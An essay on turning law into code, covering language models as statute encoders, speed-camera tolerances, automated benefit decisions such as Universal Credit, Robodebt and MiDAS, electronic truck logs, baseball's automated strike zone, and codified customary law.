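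Agreeing on terms is useful for this reason, but it doesn't make the terms correct. If the three coders had agreed on a mistaken definition at their meeting, their encodings would still have become more similar. The rise in similarity in the second week is unsurprising, since they could all consult the same list. Its size is uncertain because there were only three coders, they already knew each other, and they encoded different sections in the two weeks.

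Some of the differences did affect the meaning. The Act lists matters that a court "shall" consider in deciding whether somebody's use of a work for research or study is fair. One of the three coders recorded these matters as ordinary facts, which lost the court's obligation to consider them. A similarity score counts this difference the same way as a harmless difference in naming.

A better comparison would be to run all three programs on the same cases and check whether they give the same answers. The Australian researchers did only preliminary testing of this kind. Cristani and colleagues' method includes testing on cases: the coder encodes some examples, compares the computer's answers with her own, and reviews the code wherever the answers differ.

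This can expose conditions that seemed too obvious to write down. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may take for granted that the ban doesn't concern wheelchair users and leave this condition out, but the computer can't apply it unless she writes it down. A test case with a wheelchair user would reveal the omission.

The Australian coders often handled vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work, by marking the atom with an asterisk to show that a person must interpret it. This left the law as open to interpretation as it was, which five of the six mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment failed to do. As with Waddington's proposal, the program can't finish such a case by itself. The coders also can't get an official answer beforehand, because Australia's constitution allows its federal courts to rule only on actual disputes.

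### Language models as encoders

Language models seem to be taking over some of this work, as in the Dutch RegelRecht project. A model that handles bankruptcy law well should be less likely than a hurried student to borrow a definition from disability law. It could also produce the twelve test debtors in seconds. But someone else needs to supply the correct answer for each debtor, because if the model gets the statute wrong, the same error may end up in both the program and its tests.

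The speeding experiment points to a different problem when a model writes the code. A programmer may stop to ask whether 180 readings make one offense or 180, but a model asked for a program that enforces a 50 mph limit may simply pick an answer, and the official who asked for it will see only that the program runs. It would be safer to ask the model first for a list of everything the law leaves open, and to have someone with the authority settle those points before the model writes any code.

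If every agency used the same model, their programs would probably differ less than the 52 students' did. That would treat drivers more equally, but as with the Australian coders, agreement wouldn't show that the reading was right. A more capable model should also make fewer mistakes in law and programming. But no model, however capable, could derive a tolerance from the words "50 mph" if no legislature or police force had ever set one.

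### Who chooses the number

Practical Ethics distinguishes an algorithm that gets a fact wrong from one that is inadequate because some discretion would be better. The tool that told people a student loan would clear their fraud debts was wrong about something on which courts agree, and a lawyer with a list of test cases could have corrected it. But more testing won't reveal how many tickets a driver should get for a three-minute stretch of speeding, because somebody has to decide how lenient the law should be.

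Often a programmer chooses the number, because the program can't run without one. Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues warned against leaving such details to outside contractors. According to Robohub, they thought someone with real authority to make rules should decide. They suggested creating a body to set standards for automated enforcement and letting anyone inspect the code. Surden, who moderated their talk, pointed out that the tax software TurboTax already contains many judgments of this kind, which the American tax authority accepts more or less without question.

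Washington, DC sets its speed cameras to ticket only vehicles that exceed the limit by more than 11 mph, according to *Data Enforced* (2021). On one road with a 50 mph limit, about 5% of vehicles were going fast enough to get a ticket before the camera was installed. A year after enforcement began, the share was about 1%, and the average speed had settled at 50 mph. With that average, many drivers must still have been slightly over the limit, and a program written to the letter of the law would have fined them all.

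Some of the speeding researchers later argued for more than a tolerance. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, observe that lawmakers wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that people would enforce them with some leniency. They argue that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should keep human judgment, and its inefficiency, at another. For example, a camera could detect speeding while an officer decides whether to issue the fine.

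This would help a driver rushing a bleeding man to the hospital at 70 mph, for whom an 11 mph tolerance is not enough. It would also let officers favor their friends, as the librarian could. To limit favoritism, a city could keep the tolerance for everyone, let officers hear appeals, and then publish whom they excused and why.

The phrase "undue hardship" lets judges look at each debtor's circumstances, and any income limit takes away some of that power, so choosing a better number would not be enough. But a court could use the poverty line only to identify debtors who clearly meet the first part of the Brunner test, and send everyone above it to a judge. The family in the inherited house might then get relief that it doesn't need. The mother earning $36,000 would still have to wait for a hearing, but a program would not have discouraged her from seeking one.

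## When coded rules decide benefits: who gains and who loses

The bankruptcy tools were exercises, and no debtor relied on them. Governments run the same kind of program on millions of real claims, and some of those programs have been challenged in court. A bad result can have three different causes. Programmers may have made a mistake, so that the code doesn't do what the agency wanted. The agency may have wanted something unlawful, which the code carries out correctly. Or the agency may have cut the staff who would have noticed that something was wrong. A programmer can fix faulty code, but it takes a court, a minister or a legislature to deal with an unlawful policy, and the agency would still lack the staff it cut after either fix.

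### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or poorly paid. A computer recalculates each award every month, using an "assessment period" that normally starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures on. The computer counts the wages that arrived within the period and subtracts part of them from the maximum award.

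In 2018, Universal Credit subtracted from a claimant's maximum award 63% of earnings above a "work allowance", which was £192 a month for a parent who also got help with rent, according to the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Suppose a single mother with this allowance has a maximum award of £1,000 and earns £800 a month, due on the last day of the month. She claimed on the last day of a month, so her assessment periods start on that day. In an ordinary month her award is £1,000 − 0.63 × (£800 − £192), or £616.96.

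Because 30 June 2018 was a Saturday, one claimant's employer paid her on Friday the 29th. She had received her previous salary on 31 May, so both payments fell in the same assessment period, which ran from 31 May to 29 June.

| Assessment period | Paydays | Wages counted | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May to 29 June | 31 May and 29 June | £1,600 | £112.96 |
| 30 June to 30 July | none | £0 | £1,000.00 |
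| Both periods | two | £1,600 | £1,112.96 |
| The same wages, one payday in each period | two | £1,600 | £1,233.92 |

She loses £120.96, which is 63% of one work allowance, because in the second period she has no wages to set the allowance against. The timing hurts her more than the total loss, because the department pays each award after the period ends. She has to get through July on one salary and £113, then has one salary and £1,000 in August.

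Someone with these dates had four periods without a payday in 2018 and so lost four allowances, worth about £484 in total. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with this pattern, told the court she was losing about £500 a year.

### What the court decided and what the department changed

Johnson and three other single mothers began their cases in 2018. One of them, Claire Woods, wanted to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the National Health Service, which pays its staff on the last working day of the month. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction house instead, because it was willing to pay her in the first week. The designers of Universal Credit did not intend people to choose a career by its payday. Woods's sister also claimed the benefit, but her assessment periods began on the 15th and she never had the problem.

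The women won in the lower court on the wording of the regulation. Earnings were "to be based on" the amounts received in the period, and the judges thought this allowed a salary that plainly belonged to another month to be counted in that month instead. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that the scheme was meant to let a computer calculate awards without an official judging what each payment was for, and that the lower court's reading would have required such judgments in a great many cases. The need for automated calculation therefore helped to settle what the law meant, which is close to what Hildebrandt and Diver worry about.

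The women still won, because the judges held that the minister had acted irrationally in not making an exception to the rule. They found that the problem was common, predictable and harmful, and served no purpose of the scheme. They also accepted that a large system needs clear-cut rules and will produce some hard cases. A tradesman who is paid one lump sum for three months' work could not rely on the ruling.

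The department's main defense was the cost of changing the software. One official said a complete rebuild would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the lowest cost of a change at about £7.35 million. Staff could instead correct cases by hand, which would take about an hour and a half each. The court thought as many as 85,000 claimants might be affected. Correcting one case for each of them would take 127,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 80 people, which is large but not out of the question for a national benefit. Rose observed that anybody can work out years in advance which paydays will fall on a weekend. She added that the department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer".

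From 16 November 2020, new regulations let the department move a monthly salary into a neighboring assessment period. This first remedy was manual, although the argument had been about rebuilding the calculator. Officials admitted in the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) that the department would "largely rely on claimants reporting" a double payment. The change did not apply to earlier months, and it left out people paid every four weeks, who have thirteen paydays a year and so must have two in one assessment period. The department replied that these workers still use all twelve work allowances. That is true, but their award can drop to nothing in the month with two paydays.

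The committee asked the department to publish how many people should have had a correction and what share of them got one. The minister replied that the department didn't have the data. Without it, nobody outside the department can tell how well the remedy works. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the problem affected less than 1% of working claimants. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 85,000, which would be about 2.6% of the working households the department expected once the benefit was fully in place.

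*Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's case note on the ruling, traces the problem to the design of the computer system, but the regulations were at least as much to blame. They required wages to be counted by the date of receipt, and the computer applied that rule. They also gave staff no power to move a correctly reported salary, so even an experienced official who spotted the mistake in Johnson's award could not have corrected it.

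### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019, also mishandled the timing of people's earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme took income from tax records, often for a whole year, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging spreads her income across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government would ask her to repay benefits unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years before.

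The program calculated the averages correctly, but the policy was wrong because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the law required the government to know that before it claimed a debt. A royal commission found in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year and could ask an employer for missing payslips. Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to find the payslips themselves, and by late 2016 the scheme was sending about as many letters in a week as staff had handled cases in a year. Averaging income would have been unlawful even in a small number of cases, but a few thousand wrong debts, each with an official's name on the file, would have done far less damage and might have come to light sooner.

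When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Most payments are still to come. Fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

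### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan launched MiDAS, an unemployment insurance system that automated findings of fraud as well as debt. When the system found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer, or picked certain answers from a list, it recorded a finding of fraud. The list of possible reasons for claiming included "I needed the money", according to the complaint as summarized in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an early ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The penalty was four times the benefits in question, on top of repaying them.

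The questionnaires went to online accounts that many of these people had no reason to check, because they had stopped claiming years earlier. The state stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015, that nobody appealed | Cases | Reversed on review |
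|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the state's review, when it had covered 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so neither percentage should be read as the share of claimants who owed nothing. Wrongly accusing these people of fraud was still a serious failure, because intent separated an ordinary overpayment from a fourfold penalty, and a missing reply to a questionnaire is very poor evidence of intent.

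Human involvement roughly halved the reversal rate, to 44%, although investigators may have received a different mix of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff, and that 72% of these, or about 4,900, rested on averaging. The agency had spread a worker's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she was working in weeks when she said she was not. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff let these findings through because they were following the same bad policy as the computer, which largely explains why the reversal rate was still so high. Some of those claimants may really have worked in the weeks concerned, since the agency reversed these cases unless the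 employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

There is less evidence of programming errors. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the company that built the system said it worked as the state intended. Staff cuts are easier to document, though the software did not cause all of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* says MiDAS was supposed to let the agency shed more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The agency announced 432 layoffs in 2012, but 177 were temporary workers hired for the recession, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (2012).

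The state refunded about $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). A $55 million settlement from May 2025 concerned the collection of benefits paid during the pandemic, though news reports sometimes include it in the cost of MiDAS.

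### Writing the law for the computer

In all three systems, officials fitted a computer poorly to a law. A government can also change the law to fit the computer. In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", and since that July ministries have had to assess every bill for this. The first of the seven principles they follow is that rules should be simple and clear. Another is that rules should allow automatic processing, which in practice means using objective criteria wherever possible. Ministries can still leave room for professional judgment where a case needs it, but they now have to consider whether it does.

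Suppose a benefit for single parents depends on whether the parent is "living with a partner". An official might have to ask who cooks, who pays for the holidays and whose razor is in the bathroom. A digital-ready version of the rule would depend only on whether another adult is registered at the address. This would be faster and would spare the parent a humiliating visit. But a mother whose brother is registered at her address because he sleeps on her sofa would be refused the benefit, while one whose live-in boyfriend is still registered at his parents' house would receive it.

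The mismatch is then in the statute itself, which makes it harder to challenge. Johnson could argue that the regulations defeated the purpose of Universal Credit. The woman with the brother on her sofa can't argue that if parliament deliberately chose the address register. But the register at least had parliament's vote, unlike a threshold that a contractor picked.

Ursula Plesner and Lise Justesen, who study organizations, are less reassured by the vote. In *The Double Darkness of Digitalization* (2022), a study of how the Danish reform came about, they argue that it moved choices about public services into legal drafting and software design, two technical fields that outsiders find hard to follow. They do not measure what happened to claimants afterwards.

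*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, examines Dutch student grants and traffic fines, where computers had taken over nearly all the routine decisions. The officials who used to decide cases had lost most of their discretion. The system designers had gained a good deal, because they had to turn the law into exact instructions, and few of the legal safeguards around individual decisions applied to them.

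Governments can simplify what they tell the public about the law without simplifying the law itself. In a 2017 article, the American tax scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for cases where the tax authority explains complicated law as though it were simple, without pointing out what it has left out. *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) applies their idea to the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool where users answer a few questions to find out whether, say, an expense is deductible. They found that such tools sometimes present unsettled law as settled or skip an exception. The errors can favor either the user or the government. When an error favors the user, she may still owe the tax, because the authority is generally not bound by the tool's answer.

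If the tax tool is too strict, a taxpayer who relies on it probably won't claim her expense, so there is no refusal to appeal and no case for a court to correct. A richer taxpayer with the same expense asks an accountant, who knows that the point is arguable and claims it. Diver worried that a benefits calculator could wrongly put people off applying, and the tax tools show how an agency could build one with good intentions. Blank and Osofsky don't want to abolish the tax tools, since most people can't afford an accountant and would get even less help from the full text of the tax code.

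### People who never apply, and people at the wrong desk

Automatic systems can also do a great deal for people who are entitled to a benefit but never receive it. Massachusetts used to choose a health plan for poor residents who qualified for free insurance but hadn't picked one themselves. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that when the state stopped doing this, new enrollment fell by about a third, even though people only had to choose a plan. The people who didn't enroll as a result were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. A state can only enroll people automatically if it can work out who qualifies without asking them much, so the finding is a strong argument for exact rules.

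The evidence for calculators is more indirect. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) sent letters to Californians who had probably missed out on the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Like a calculator, some of the letters showed prominently how much money was at stake, and this raised the response from about 23% to 31%. But these people had already filed a tax return and only had to send back a form. Elizabeth Linos and colleagues (2022) sent letters and text messages to about a million Californian households, many of which would have had to file a return first, and found no effect. Telling someone about a benefit seems to help only if the remaining steps are easy.

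Automation can also add steps for claimants. From 2007 Indiana replaced caseworkers assigned to particular families with call centers and online forms. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023) compared counties that switched early with those that had not yet switched. A year later, enrollment was down by about 15% for food assistance and 24% for cash welfare. Indiana had automated the paperwork but still left claimants with the burden of proof, which Massachusetts had removed.

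The other argument for software is that human officials decide inconsistently. American disability examiners get their cases more or less at random, so differences in their approval rates reflect the examiners more than the applicants. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the examiner determined the result, a result that affected their income for years.

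Some of the differences are between ethnic groups. Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink (2017) sent invented inquiries to all of Germany's welfare offices. Senders with foreign names got replies as often as senders with German names, but the replies they got were less useful and might have discouraged them from applying. In Florida, Sanford Schram and colleagues (2009) asked welfare caseworkers what they would do about invented clients who had broken a rule. When the file mentioned a discrediting detail, such as an earlier penalty, caseworkers became more likely to punish a client with a typically Black name, but not one with a typically white name.

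Coded rules would remove a lot of this, though less than it first seems. Examiners disagree about disability because there is no formula for deciding whether a person with chronic pain can work. Counting wages is easy to encode, but it never gave prejudiced officials much discretion. Coded rules are most promising for tasks between these two, such as the German offices' replies, because a website gives Mehmet and Michael the same list of documents. Penalties like Florida's would also be easy to encode and would apply equally, but then no one could excuse a client who missed an appointment because her child was in the hospital.

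### Winners and losers under an exact rule

People do best under exact rules when their circumstances are ordinary and correctly entered in official records. They get their money quickly, whether or not an official likes them. People whom officials used to treat with suspicion gain even more if their records are also correct.

The losers tend to be people whose income is uneven or whose circumstances don't fit the time periods the software uses. Robodebt and MiDAS both misjudged people who worked for only part of a year or quarter, the people unemployment benefits are meant to help. Averaging income would not have harmed people who earned a steady wage all year, but few of them were claiming benefits.

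Sometimes the same rule hurts one claimant and rewards a better-paid one, though nobody decided that it should. The mother on £800 a month lost £121 when two paydays fell in the same period. If she earned £1,500 a month and everything else stayed the same, her normal award would be £175.96 a month, or £351.92 over two months. With both salaries counted in one period, she would get nothing for that period and the full £1,000 for the next, leaving her £648 better off. The department acknowledged to its advisory committee that some claimants gained in this way, and thought they were likely to be in better-paid households without childcare costs to reclaim.

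### How people got the decisions reversed

Claimants in Michigan could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, a commission and finally a court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a later ruling in the same litigation, the Sixth Circuit relied partly on these steps when it held that two supervisors were immune from being sued. Yet only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7%, were resolved on appeal, while 62,784 were never appealed. People had 30 days to appeal, and some never saw the notice. The state's review did far more good because it reopened cases without waiting for anyone to ask. Even so, Kohl, who represented some of the claimants, writes that the agency still treats wrong findings as final if the claimant missed the deadline, and still garnishes people's wages to collect on them.

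In Australia, successful individual appeals did little to change the scheme. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government could have appealed, which would have led to a public decision at a higher level. Instead, it canceled the debts in those cases and kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so the next person with an averaged debt could not know that others had already won. The scheme collapsed only after legal aid lawyers took a test case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019.

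Johnson's case went better because she challenged the rule itself from the start. A charity and specialist lawyers supported her and the other women, and the facts were not in dispute. It still took more than two years to get from the first claims to the new regulations, and Woods had taken the job at the livestock auction long before then.

Delay does less harm to claimants if the agency also has to wait before collecting. Under the 2025 settlement over pandemic benefits, Michigan may not collect an overpayment until the claimant has used up her appeals and had a chance to ask for a waiver, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The state will lose some money because a few people will appeal only to put off paying. But a claimant who is right keeps her wages while she proves it, and the agency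 has a reason to answer her promptly because it can't collect until it does.

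## What happens to a practice after its norms are fixed

Most of the claimants in these cases learned how the rule worked only after it had cost them money. Truck drivers and baseball players work under the same rules every working day, so they have time to adapt. For decades, people applied the written limits on both groups with some flexibility. Then a machine began to check those limits exactly, and researchers have records from before and after the change.

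### Truckers and the electronic log

Federal rules have limited the hours of American truck drivers since the 1930s to keep tired drivers off the road. A driver has 14 hours from the start of a shift, may drive for 11 of them, and must then take 10 hours off. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes involve a fatigued driver.

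Truck drivers used to record their own hours on paper, so someone who reached a truck stop twenty minutes over the limit could write down an earlier time. Paper records also allowed worse abuses. According to *'Data Driven' Review*, truckers, their employers and their customers have always got around the limits when it was profitable.

On December 18, 2017, the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and is hard to manipulate. The limits on driving hours stayed the same. The department had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

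Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that prediction against four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* explains their design. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers used eight of them as a control group and compared them with small carriers that had probably waited until the devices were mandatory. If police everywhere had started writing more speeding tickets in 2018, tickets would have risen in both groups.

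Drivers obeyed the hours rule more after the mandate. Single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019), the researchers' own summary, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% at first, and by more than half once the government strictly enforced the mandate. But single-truck carriers also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Their crashes did not fall and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking reports estimated increases of 11.6% for the smallest carriers and 9% for those with two to 20 trucks.

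Scott argues in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that the mandate cut drivers' productivity, so they tried to work faster. Suppose a driver has a delivery 638 miles away and averages 58 mph, which takes exactly 11 hours. Roadworks then delay her by half an hour. With a paper log, she could drive for 11.5 hours and write down 11. With an electronic log, she can deliver late or make up the time by averaging almost 61 mph over the remaining 10.5 hours. If her company pays her by the mile, she has a good reason to speed up.

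The speeding result is open to dispute. An industry critic named Bryan, quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, accepted the crash finding but had seen speeding violations fall. He credited the tracking systems that companies often buy with the logs, which can report a truck's speed to the office. That could be true of larger fleets but not of a driver who owns her one truck and has no office watching her. The crash result has a weakness too, because 2018 was a boom year for freight and small carriers may have responded differently from the eight giants. The Transportation Department's later report to Congress, as FreightWaves describes it, found fewer hours violations but could not isolate the effect on safety. The evidence is strong that exact enforcement changed the conduct it measured, fairly good that it pushed some drivers toward unmeasured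 conduct, and weak on whether the roads became more dangerous.

Karen Levy began her fieldwork among truckers while the mandate was still a prospect. *The Contexts of Control* (Levy 2015) describes fleet-management systems that send a remote dispatcher detailed data on a truck's location and the driver's behavior. The dispatcher can use this information, which only the driver used to have, to dispute the driver's account of the road or of his own tiredness. The government asked only for a record of hours, but Levy's *Data Driven* shows that the devices support further surveillance by trucking firms and other companies. Agre's account of capture predicts this kind of reuse.

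The law set 11 hours of driving as a maximum, but the log can turn it into something closer to a quota. A driver who feels exhausted after eight hours may have to explain to his dispatcher why he isn't using the other three. Phenomenal World (2022), reviewing Levy's book, goes further and attributes the failure to reduce accidents to the truckers' loss of skill and autonomy. The crash data can't confirm that, because paying drivers by the mile would produce the same result.

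Drivers also lost the ability to make small exceptions for themselves, which probably made the formal rule harder to defend. In 2020 the regulator loosened it. For example, a driver who ran into unexpected bad weather or traffic could extend the 14-hour day by up to two hours. All drivers could use this exception openly, including those who had never been willing to falsify a log.

### The strike zone in numbers

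When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary zone over home plate and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give him a "walk" to first base.

The old rulebook put the top of the strike zone midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his pants, and the bottom just below his kneecap, as he stood ready to swing. Umpires called a slightly different zone. The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), reports that their zone had rounded corners, was more favorable to pitchers, and ran from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height. Although no rule required it, umpires also shrank the zone when a batter had two strikes, so that a doubtful pitch was less likely to end his turn.

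A camera system needs a strike zone it can calculate, and the rulebook's definition worked poorly for this. Engineers first tried the three-dimensional box that the rulebook describes, but curving pitches nicked its edges and the calls seemed inconsistent. They then tried a flat zone at the front of the plate, but the system would call a strike on a slow curveball that clipped the zone and landed in the dirt, a call no baseball viewer would accept. Moving the flat zone 8.5 inches back, to the middle of the plate, brought the calls closer to the umpires'. The league began trials in 2019, and Blum (2024), in *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks*, reported that it was still working on the zone's shape five years later.

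The final zone is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height, so he can no longer shrink it by crouching. For a 6-foot batter, it runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the zone. Because a baseball is about 2.9 inches across, the center of a strike can pass through an area of roughly (17 + 2.9) × (19.1 + 2.9), or 438 square inches.

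The minor leagues tested two ways of using the cameras. Either the system called every pitch, or the umpire made the calls and players could challenge a few of them. When the system called every pitch, batters walked more often and games dragged. Catchers also had no use for "framing", the craft of catching a pitch just outside the zone so smoothly that the umpire calls it a strike. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches in Triple-A, the highest minor league, 60% preferred challenges, 24% preferred umpires alone and 16% wanted the cameras to call every pitch. When MLB (2025) announced the challenge system for 2026, it named the players' preference as a key reason for choosing it.

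The players had a stake in this. Catchers had spent years learning to frame pitches, a skill that, from the batter's side, means getting umpires to make wrong calls. In a league survey during spring training in 2025, fans were less attached to the umpire than the players were, and 69% wanted full automation.

### The first season of challenges

Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when it fails. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can make a challenge, by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds and without help from the bench. The scoreboard shows the result about 15 seconds later.

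Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 season, or 4.35 a game, and 5,686 (54%) succeeded, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the overall success rate doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that umpires called a record 92.83% of pitches correctly in 2025.

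Challenges changed little more than two calls a game, but umpires' own calls changed more than that. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared calls up to April 25 with calls from the same weeks of 2025, counting a spot as inside the zone if umpires called strikes there at least half the time. For a 6-foot batter, the zone shrank from about 454 square inches to 439, almost exactly the calculated area. The result was practically the same when the analyst restored the umpires' original calls on successfully challenged pitches. Umpires called strikes on 40.8% of fastballs in the four inches above the new upper limit, down from 54.3% in 2025.

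The leniency toward batters with two strikes was also fading. Compared with 2025, the zone was 8% smaller when the batter had no strikes but only 1% smaller when he had two, so the two zones were now closer in size. The analyst was confident that the effect existed but unsure how large it was, because there were few pitches in each situation.

The league had kept human umpires partly for their feel for the game, but within a month the umpires were giving some of it up. An umpire who knows that any close call may appear on a scoreboard in front of 40,000 people has a strong reason to call the machine's zone. The challenges can't explain all of the change. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* shows that umpires were already tightening the zone before the challenge system arrived, and the league had changed how it evaluated them. Either way, a person who stays in charge of a decision may stop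 using his own judgment if somebody checks each decision against a machine.

Play changed too, at least early on. According to NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*, batters walked in 9.8% of their turns during the first month, which would be the highest full-season rate since 1950. Cold weather always makes April pitching wilder, and the Miami manager expected the rate to return to normal. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026) found batters were swinging at 46.2% of pitches, down from at least 47.2% in each of the previous five seasons.

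Left-handed batters gained from the change because the old practice had put them at a disadvantage that nobody had chosen. All major-league catchers throw right-handed, which makes it easier for them to frame pitches on the side of the plate farther from a left-handed batter. *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026. Here's why* (2026) reports that in some past seasons as many as 2.7% of all pitches to left-handers were low-and-outside balls that umpires called strikes.

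UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), by a group that grades umpires, treats the new system as a formal redefinition of a strike. The group used to give umpires a margin of error because nobody could say exactly where the zone ended, but it has now dropped the margin and grades them on the official numbers. Before 2026, the called zone could shift from year to year while the rulebook stayed the same. Anyone who wanted to change 53.5% to 54% would now have to persuade the league's competition committee of six owners, four players and one umpire.

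### Custom as the chiefs described it

The official strike zone is less than a year old, too new to show what happens when a norm stays fixed while the lives of the people under it change. Colonial Africa offers a much longer record, though its norms were fixed on paper rather than in software.

British officials governed much of Africa through chiefs and wanted to know which law the chiefs should apply. Custom was mostly unwritten, and people argued over it again in each dispute. Officials asked chiefs and older men what the custom was and wrote down the answers as rules. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), a history of colonial Malawi and Zambia, Martin Chanock argues that these men were losing their hold over women and the young, and described a custom that would restore it. The officials wanted order and were inclined to believe them. In Natal, now part of South Africa, the colonial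 government drew up a code of "native law" in 1878 and made it binding in 1891. The code kept most African women under the guardianship of a man for life.

Under a South African statute of 1927, the property of a Black man who died without a will generally went to his closest male relative. The rule was still in force in 2002, when the father of two young girls died in Khayelitsha, a township outside Cape Town. He had not married their mother. His own father claimed the family's home and planned to sell it to pay for the funeral.

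In that case, *Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha*, the Constitutional Court struck down both the statute and the preference for male heirs in 2004. In a passage that the legal scholar Mwambene quotes, the court contrasted the official rules of customary law with "living" customary law, the norms that people actually observe. In the older practice, an heir took over both the dead man's property and his duty to support his family. How an heir should support a family is much harder to write down than who inherits the house. By 2004 many families no longer lived together on shared land, and heirs often took the property and left the widow and children to manage alone.

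People kept adapting their customs after the colonial record was written, but anyone who preferred an old rule could use the record to enforce it against relatives who had adopted a newer one. The record was also biased from the start. A century later, nobody can say exactly how much of the gap between the record and practice comes from that bias and how much from later changes in custom.

South African courts now try to find out what a community does today. When a chief of the Valoyi people, in the north of the country, died in 1968 without a male heir, his eldest daughter did not succeed him because she was a woman. In the 1990s the community's own institutions decided that she should be chief. Her cousin sued, and the lower courts ruled for him because past custom required a man. In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008) the Constitutional Court reversed them, holding that a community has the right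 to change its customs.

This approach takes work. When the same court had to decide in 2013 whether a Tsonga husband needed his first wife's consent to marry a second wife, it gathered statements from people in such marriages, traditional leaders and scholars, whose accounts disagreed. The judgment is now itself a written source that later courts will have to check against practice. Radebe (2025), in *Embracing Living Customary Law*, complains that university teaching still often relies on the codified versions.

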